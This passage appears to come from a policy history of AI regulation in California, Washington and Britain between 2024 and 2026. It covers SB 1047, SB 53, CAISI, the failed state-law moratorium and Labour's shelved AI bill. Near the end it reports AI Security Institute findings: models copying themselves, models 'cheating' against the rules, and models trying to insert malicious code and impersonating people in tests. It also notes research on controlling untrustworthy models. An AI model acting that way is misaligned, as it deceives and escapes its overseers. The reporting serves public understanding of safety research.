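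Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Elon Musk, a large Californian trade union and many AI-safety research groups also supported it. The opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta. Many business associations also opposed the bill, including one for land-title companies, although these companies presumably had no plans to train a model costing $100 million.

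If SB 1047 had become law, it would have been unusually good evidence of the community's influence, because the community helped design it and most of the leading companies opposed it.

### The opponents' four main arguments

Critics reasonably questioned why a legislature should impose costs on the basis of a danger nobody had demonstrated. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with the help of chatbots and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, and colleagues argued that what matters is marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do, and that researchers had barely measured it.

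Supporters replied that the bill was meant for future models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that existing models had been trained with only about a tenth of the computation in the bill's threshold. The committee thought GPT-4 was unlikely to cause critical harm, but warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if legislators waited for a disaster. Much of the bill also required companies to test their models, which would produce the missing evidence. The critics' argument is strong against a pause, but weaker against a testing requirement like this.

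Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to control. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023 with an old comparison from Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast the AI-safety community as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. The risk of capture was a serious objection to the licences that Altman and Microsoft wanted in 2023, because a licence costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, and the leading companies would have the most experts to help write the standards.

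The argument that regulation would entrench the largest developers is harder to apply to SB 1047. The bill had no licensing system, and its sponsors explained in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that nearly all start-ups would have few or no new duties. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded to comply, yet they fought the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by several large technology companies, still made the entrenchment argument against it. If the largest developers had expected that result, they would have had good reason to support the bill.

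The dispute over open models was harder to resolve. Open models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without a large company's permission, and outsiders can find flaws that the developer's own staff miss. Start-up founders feared that Meta and others would stop publishing their best models if they could be liable for what strangers did with those models. The committee partly addressed this fear by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

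But the committee's own figures supported part of the founders' case. According to a leak that the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour started to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. Somebody could therefore begin to alter a model with about one sixty-five-millionth of the original data, and the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against that. The bill's supporters saw this as a reason to be careful about publishing very powerful models at all, while opponents concluded that no responsible company could publish one under the bill. Both sides reasoned correctly from this fact but disagreed about how much an open model is worth.

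Opponents argued that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on, leaving an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI and other countries building on its models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that only a "clear federal framework" would protect America's lead, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, and that companies couldn't avoid it by leaving California because it applied to any company doing business there. Safety tests would also have cost little compared with a $100 million training run, and the duty to guard models against sophisticated hackers might have helped America keep its lead. The China argument is stronger against a long unilateral pause, which could eliminate that lead.

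### Amendments, votes and the veto

In June 2024 the Assembly committee made SB 1047 stricter by requiring outside audits. In August Wiener made concessions that some people thought weakened the bill (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Calvin explains the changes from the sponsors' side in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
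| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audit | An auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | A yearly audit, from 2026 |
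| Fine-tuning | A threshold based on computation | The same, plus a minimum cost of $10 million |

The concessions changed Anthropic's position. Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", according to techyes. OpenAI still opposed it. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, said they weren't surprised. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table".

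Democrats in Congress also opposed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but thought this one focused too much on hypothetical dangers and neglected misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). AI ethics researchers had made the same complaint in 2023. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna opposed the bill too. All three represented the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the affected companies and their employees were based.

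The state senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 and the senate accepted the amended version by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill kept a large majority, but opposition in the senate grew even though the text had become milder. This suggests that the summer's campaign mattered more to some senators than the bill's wording.

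Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a threshold based on size and cost could create a "false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

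Yet Newsom rejected the opponents' more sweeping claims. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint had merit, because if small models were the danger, Newsom could have asked for a broader bill, though that would have affected many more companies.

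His other remarks suggest that the economy mattered more to him. He opened the message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, whom he did not mention in the message. The CalChamber (2024) statement thanking him also focused on innovation and California's place as the industry's global hub.

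Newsom cited the US AISI as an example of better, evidence-based work. Less than four months later, Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the institute's creation. Newsom also appointed Fei-Fei Li and other experts to advise on new rules, and in 2025 California passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

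### How the companies changed their position

OpenAI had always supported regulation more strongly in general than in particular cases. In 2022 it told European officials they shouldn't treat a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 as high-risk in itself. Altman's request for licences in May 2023 was bolder, but no bill then before Congress would have created them. When OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047, it still said it supported federal regulation.

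By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for much less regulation. It advised the Trump administration to let companies work with the federal government voluntarily and to protect them from state AI laws through preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. OpenAI called this the "freedom to innovate" and emphasised competition with China, whose company DeepSeek had surprised American investors in January with a powerful open model. In May, two years after asking senators for licensing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released AI models would be "disastrous".

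Some companies changed their positions more than others. Meta had never wanted licensing, so it had little to change. Anthropic had been wary of licensing in 2023, but in March 2025 it still wanted the government to test powerful models for threats to national security.

Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, but his circumstances had also changed. In 2023 he was talking to a Congress that liked the idea of regulation but was unlikely to pass any. By 2025 states were considering hundreds of AI bills, some of which might become law. OpenAI was also raising enormous sums to compete, and the White House was hostile to safety rules. Asking for licences would have been against OpenAI's interests, whatever Altman believed.

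## What did Trump's return undo, and what survived?

Donald Trump ended the federal requirement that AI companies report their largest models to the government. He kept the government's AI testing body, under new names and with a narrower job, and his advisers adopted some research and biosecurity proposals the AI-safety community had long wanted. They also tried to stop the states from regulating AI, but Congress refused. By 2026 California had binding rules on frontier AI of a kind that Congress had never passed.

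### The promise to repeal

In December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on Day One" (Lovelace, 2024). Republicans put the promise in their platform in July 2024. They called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and backed AI development based on free speech instead (Fortune, 2024).

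Critics of the order complained mainly about censorship, burdens on business and its sections on equity, and rarely mentioned extinction. *Trump's AI vision*, a column in TheBlaze, did object to "hypothetical existential risks", but listed them after equity and climate change. The reporting duty seems to have been revoked largely because of objections to other parts of the order.

Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for reporting large training runs, but it hadn't finished the rule, so the reporting duty ended with the order. The White House defended the repeal in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) as the removal of "onerous and unnecessary government control". That description is strong, since the reporting duty probably applied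 to no finished model when Biden introduced it.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. He gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan: his science adviser, Michael Kratsios; his special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks; and his national security adviser. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. As Fortune (2025) noted, the new order didn't specify what that covered. The US AISI therefore stayed open, but its staff had no assurance that it would survive the review.

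### Vance in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance made the case for the new approach on 11 February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and he refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

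Vance feared that heavy regulation would kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also thought it would protect the companies already in the lead. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Marc Andreessen had used this argument against licensing in 2023. The argument was weaker by the time Vance spoke, because OpenAI would ask the administration a month later to protect it from state laws.

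Sacks, a venture capitalist, was blunter in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that suited it and blamed the company for much of the state regulation he thought was hurting start-ups. Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The investors who had organised against safety rules in 2023 now had allies in the White House, much as the AI-safety community had under Biden.

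Near the end of his speech, Vance said his approach didn't mean that all concerns about safety would "go out the window". That turned out to be a fair description of what happened to the testing institute.

### How the testing body changed

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But Lutnick kept the institute's central task. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

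Some of CAISI's other tasks had more to do with competition. Lutnick wanted it to compare American AI with that of rival countries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. It was also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the reform as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

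The tests support the first view, since checking whether a model can help somebody make a chemical weapon is the same work under either name. Lutnick's word "demonstrable" supports the second, because some dangers are hard to demonstrate before they happen. His examples still included worries that the community shared with security officials, but left out its most distinctive worry, that a model might copy itself or escape human control. The companies had promised in July 2023 to test for both.

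CAISI expanded its agreements with AI companies under Trump. The institute signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024 and later renegotiated them to match Trump's priorities. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them.

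Trump's officials had access to more companies than Biden's did. But participation was still voluntary, and Congress hadn't given the center permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The center had more trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly, its first, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 the job went to Collin Burns, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware reports that he was out after four days, and cites a Washington Post report that White House officials worried about his links with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government over military use of its models. Chris Fall replaced him. The community had spent years helping its experts into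 government, but Burns seems to have lost the post because of his background as a safety researcher.

By October 2026 the center had become CAISSI, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. There they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

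Some of the center's work with partners continued. By March 2026 it had begun helping federal agencies evaluate AI tools before using them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. In October the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But outsiders can't check unpublished evaluations, and staff who report to a president's advisers may find it harder to deliver bad news about an industry he wants to promote.

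### What the Action Plan kept

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan described a race for "global dominance" that America had to win. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, and that federal agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". It also encouraged open models and left decisions about releasing them to developers.

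The same plan took several technical dangers seriously. It conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", a point safety researchers also make. Engineers often couldn't explain why a model had produced a particular output, which made it risky to use in war. The full recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), therefore include a programme on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. The Pentagon's research agency would run it with CAISI's help.

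The plan also put CAISI in charge of testing whether frontier models posed cyber risks or could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its rationale was that America led in AI, so the dangers in American models would soon be present in its adversaries' models too. This gave officials who cared mainly about China a reason to test American systems.

America's AI Action Plan went further on biosecurity than Biden had. It called for every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and verified customers, and for the government to enforce this instead of accepting voluntary assurances. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers, since someone refused by one supplier might try another. RAND's Jeff Alstott had asked for controls on synthetic DNA in 2023.

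| Measure | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations | Trump revoked the order that created it | Ended |
| Duty to report large computing clusters | It went with the same order | Ended |
| Federal testing body | US AISI became CAISI, then CAISSI | Renamed, with different tasks |
| Testing before release, by agreement | More companies joined | Kept and extended |
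| Screening of synthetic DNA | The Action Plan called for enforcement | Kept as a goal, and strengthened on paper |
| Research on interpretability and control | The Action Plan made it a priority | Kept |
| Federal guidance on diversity and misinformation in AI | The Action Plan recommended that NIST delete its references to both | Marked for removal |

The surviving measures had supporters well beyond the AI-safety community. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the administration to build on the institute, citing its "broad industry support". Americans for Responsible Innovation thought many of the plan's provisions reflected a bipartisan consensus. Security agencies wanted to know about new weapons risks, and companies preferred one federal testing centre to several regulators. So the plan is poor evidence that the community still influenced Trump's officials.

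The AI testing body's survival suggests that the safety community's earlier work had lasted. By January 2025 the body already had staff, methods and agreements with companies, and officials concerned about weapons had a reason to keep it. Researchers who studied discrimination had no such protection. Some of them had complained in 2023 that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from their concerns in Washington, and under Trump they lost far more than the safety community did.

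### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Sacks and Kratsios supported the provision, and it was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that start-ups couldn't follow fifty sets of rules, and that differing state laws would help China.

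The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. So Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, as reported in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In late June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the ban to five years. She abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment that removed the ban.

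Fewer senators had opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, according to IAPP. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Once Blackburn had changed sides, her colleagues had little reason to vote publicly for a provision that was going to fail.

Several groups had opposed the ban, and they wanted to protect different laws:

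- Child-safety campaigners and parents feared that it would block rules on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Blackburn mentioned her work with parents when she explained her amendment, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).
- States' rights conservatives disliked having Washington overrule their legislatures. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against the ban. Axios (2025) found that Republican senators also worried about losing popular internet grants.
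- The music industry wanted to keep a Tennessee law of 2024 that protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. In her floor speech Blackburn complained that Congress hadn't passed the No Fakes Act, a federal bill on the same problem.
- Consumer and privacy groups organised calls to senators. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) described the ban as a gift to the technology industry.
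- AI-safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against it because it would have blocked state laws on frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it in The New York Times.

Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome, and her stated reasons were about privacy, children and performers. Maria Cantwell, her Democratic co-sponsor on the amendment, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Safety groups may have done useful work in private, such as briefing staff or bringing other campaigners together. But they benefited from a victory that was mainly other people's work, and the ban would probably have failed without them.

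### The executive order of December 2025

Three weeks after the vote, the Action Plan proposed a milder version of the same idea, in which agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money for AI. But it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". In the autumn Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and failed again.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband funding. The order singled out a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Trump also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

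A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and similar laws would remain in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. Trump's order immediately made legislators less certain that their laws would last, and it gave poorer states a financial reason to hesitate.

Trump's order also shows which opponents the White House had learned to respect. It called for a draft from Sacks and Kratsios that would leave state child-safety laws alone, with no equivalent exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. If AI-safety groups had been the strongest part of the coalition that summer, the White House would probably have offered them something too.

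### California, New York and Illinois

Gavin Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. In between, Newsom's appointed expert advisers, including Fei-Fei Li, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, her contribution to the groundwork for SB 53 made the new bill harder to dismiss as the work of people worried about extinction.

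| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban, but companies publish summaries of their risk assessments |
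| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets each large company write its own safety plan, then requires the company to follow it. This answers Newsom's worry about imposing strict standards that nobody yet knew how to write, but a company with a vague plan has little to fear. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company whose annual revenue is hundreds of times larger. Like Biden's order, SB 53 gives no official the power to keep a model off the market.

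SB 53 went further than Biden's order by making companies publish information that they could previously have given to the government in private. Companies must also send California's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter if companies keep their most capable systems in-house for months before releasing them.

The AI-safety community can reasonably claim some of the credit for SB 53. Encode helped sponsor the bill, and its threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in Alstott's testimony. Anthropic supported the bill, while technology trade associations opposed it. But the leading companies had already promised to publish safety plans, so SB 53 burdened them much less than SB 1047 would have, which also made it easier to pass.

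New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law, and she signed it in December, days after Trump's order. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. Illinois followed with SB 315, and California added more AI laws in September 2026.

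Most of these duties start later than the headlines suggest. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers in California to publish safety plans and risk assessments, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's main duties begin on 1 January 2027. New laws in California and Illinois also normally take effect in January, though legislators can choose another date.

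## Why did British governments put growth before safety legislation?

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. By September 2026 it had changed prime ministers and still hadn't introduced a bill. Ministers wanted AI investment for a weak economy and, according to people in the party, also feared a backlash from Donald Trump's administration. They never argued that the danger from AI was imaginary. Meanwhile, the testing institute that Rishi Sunak had founded got a new name and more money, and a growing number of MPs and peers asked for the law that Labour had promised.

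### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had already said he wanted to require companies to report plans to train models beyond a certain level of capability, test them under independent oversight and keep them secure. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

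These ideas closely resembled the AI-safety community's proposals in Washington. Kyle may well have taken them from Joe Biden's executive order, since he complained that America and the European Union were leaving Sunak behind. If so, the community influenced Labour's plans indirectly.

The promise weakened as soon as Labour took office. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which set out the new government's programme that July, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The text names a bill for the promise on employment rights, but none for the promise on AI.

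The expected bill would have required companies to give their models to the institute for testing. Early in 2025 ministers postponed it until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* repeats two accounts that Labour sources gave to The Guardian. One source said there were still "no hard proposals". Another said a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Officials may have written a draft that ministers never agreed on.

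By June 2025 Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and it would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. In September Keir Starmer, the prime minister, replaced him with Liz Kendall. By then the government had not published even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. By January 2026 ministers had postponed the consultation too, and an official said a single bill was probably unsuitable (Hersey, 2026, *UK 'working with the community' on AI regulation, says govt official*).

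The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, despite the government's repeated commitments (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments (DLA Piper, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). These tests would have fewer safeguards than usual. Industry groups welcomed the idea but wanted clearer rules, while critics worried that Parliament would have less chance to scrutinise changes (Figueiredo, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, 2026).

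That month Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the government was relying on its testing institute, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulation at the point of use means a hospital or bank must follow its own sector's rules when it uses AI, while the company that built the model has few duties. Sunak's white paper of March 2023 set out essentially the same policy. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and his government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill either.

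### The turn to growth

Starmer had made economic growth his government's first priority, but the economy barely grew in the second half of 2024. In January 2025 he published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and accepted all fifty of its recommendations, which included much more public computing power, special zones for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. Kyle told the Commons that AI was "set to define our shared future economic and social progress" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

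A year later the government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Over the same year it postponed the frontier bill and the consultation on it. The civil service could evidently move quickly on AI when ministers wanted it to.

Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan and recommended that the government keep supporting the testing institute. So the turn to growth did not mean that accelerationists had replaced everyone who worried about catastrophe. Clifford had argued in 2023 that people would only adopt AI they trusted. Ministers were still using that argument in June 2026, when *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) set the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and said that this depended on public confidence in AI's safety.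 But ministers did not think that confidence required a law on frontier models.

In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, where JD Vance had attacked safety regulation. About sixty other countries signed. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The government's explanation is plausible, because the statement dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI and contained little of use to a government worried about catastrophe. So although the refusal certainly didn't hurt ministers' relations with Trump, it is weak evidence that they had lost interest in frontier risk.

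Trump's state visit that September better showed what Britain hoped to gain. The two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. The deal also provided for cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies. But Washington suspended the deal in December during trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on large technology companies. Holding back on AI law had not protected Britain from American pressure on other subjects.

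### Why ministers held back

Ministers wanted AI investment because the economy was weak, but that doesn't fully explain why they shelved a law that would have covered only a handful of rich companies. They also feared making Britain less attractive, as one of the Labour sources described. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* likewise attributes the lack of a bill to concern that new rules would stifle the technology. Companies can gain a lot from this fear without lobbying, because ministers already know that a data centre can go to another country.

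There is less evidence of direct lobbying. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports concern in December 2025 that ministers were moving cautiously because of pressure from industry and the United States. Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a petition by a digital rights group, accuses Starmer of having "succumbed to pressure from Big Tech", but doesn't identify a meeting or a document that changed his mind.

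The case that ministers feared a backlash from Washington is somewhat stronger. Computing reports that this fear repeatedly delayed the bill, and the timing fits, since the postponement came soon after Trump took office. But Computing relies on anonymous sources, and fear of Trump can't explain the vague promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, when Biden was still president. This motive is also hard to separate from the hope of investment, because most of the companies Britain wanted to attract were American.

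Copyright made the AI bill harder to write. In December 2024 ministers proposed to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. Musicians, writers and publishers were furious, and the two Houses of Parliament spent months sending a data bill back and forth over the issue. The resulting law required the government to report on copyright and AI. Ministers updated Parliament in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (UK Parliament, 2025) and announced the full report in *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026).

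In the second statement, Kendall valued the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £146 billion, so ministers could harm growth by siding with either industry. GlobalCapital reported in August 2026 that they still had no firm position. Kyle's decision to put copyright and frontier safety in the same bill tied a fairly narrow set of safety duties to this dispute, and probably lengthened a delay that had already begun.

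The voluntary system also made a law seem less urgent. Narayan said in August 2026 that it was "really, really unique" for Britain to see frontier models before release, a privilege it shared only with the United States. He told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, but didn't want to obsess over the mechanism (ITPro's *Reports*). His argument is reasonable while the companies cooperate, but Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that the companies could withdraw at any time. The bill would have removed that option.

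Ministers put growth first despite public support for regulation. City AM cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 90% wanted approval before companies trained frontier models. But such polls don't measure how much people care about regulation compared with the cost of living or the health service. Voters could support regulation without voting against a government that delayed it. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence likewise blamed the delay on "competing priorities".

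### What the institute's new name changed

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. To many observers, this looked like an attempt to please the Trump administration.

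Yet at the Munich Security Conference that month, Kyle also warned that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be catastrophic. Howard Lutnick left loss of control off his list of dangers when he renamed the American institute four months later, so the two name changes were less alike than they appeared.

| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million over two financial years | £240 million granted in 2025, with a budget of about £66 million a year |
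| Technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tested models for both | Kept |
| Loss of control | Tested how well models could act on their own | Kept, with more research on self-copying, control and alignment |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the social effects it planned to study | Dropped |
| Crime | No separate team | A new team with the Home Office |
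| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The later budget figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece. By those figures, annual funding rose by about a third before adjusting for inflation. Some of the staff growth came before the name change, so Kyle's announcement can't have caused all of it. But a body concerned with national security may have been easier to defend when the Treasury was looking for savings.

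The institute's publications also suggest that it kept its original interests. In April 2025 its researchers released RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The institute's research agenda, published in May, included ways of keeping an untrustworthy model under control. In July it launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that, in simplified test environments, models' success rate on self-copying tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The institute could easily have stopped this work if its new name had meant abandoning research on loss of control.

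By 2026 the institute was also studying what it called cheating, in which a model pursues a task outside its instructions or against the rules. It found that more capable models might cheat in ways that were more damaging and harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). GlobalCapital reports that in one of the institute's tests, models tried to insert malicious code into real software and pretended to be real people.

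In November 2026 the institute told Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reports the institute's view that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

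Bias was the main subject the institute dropped. The institute still studied some social effects, such as AI's ability to persuade people, but researchers concerned about discrimination no longer had a place there, much as in Washington.

### ControlAI and its supporters in Parliament

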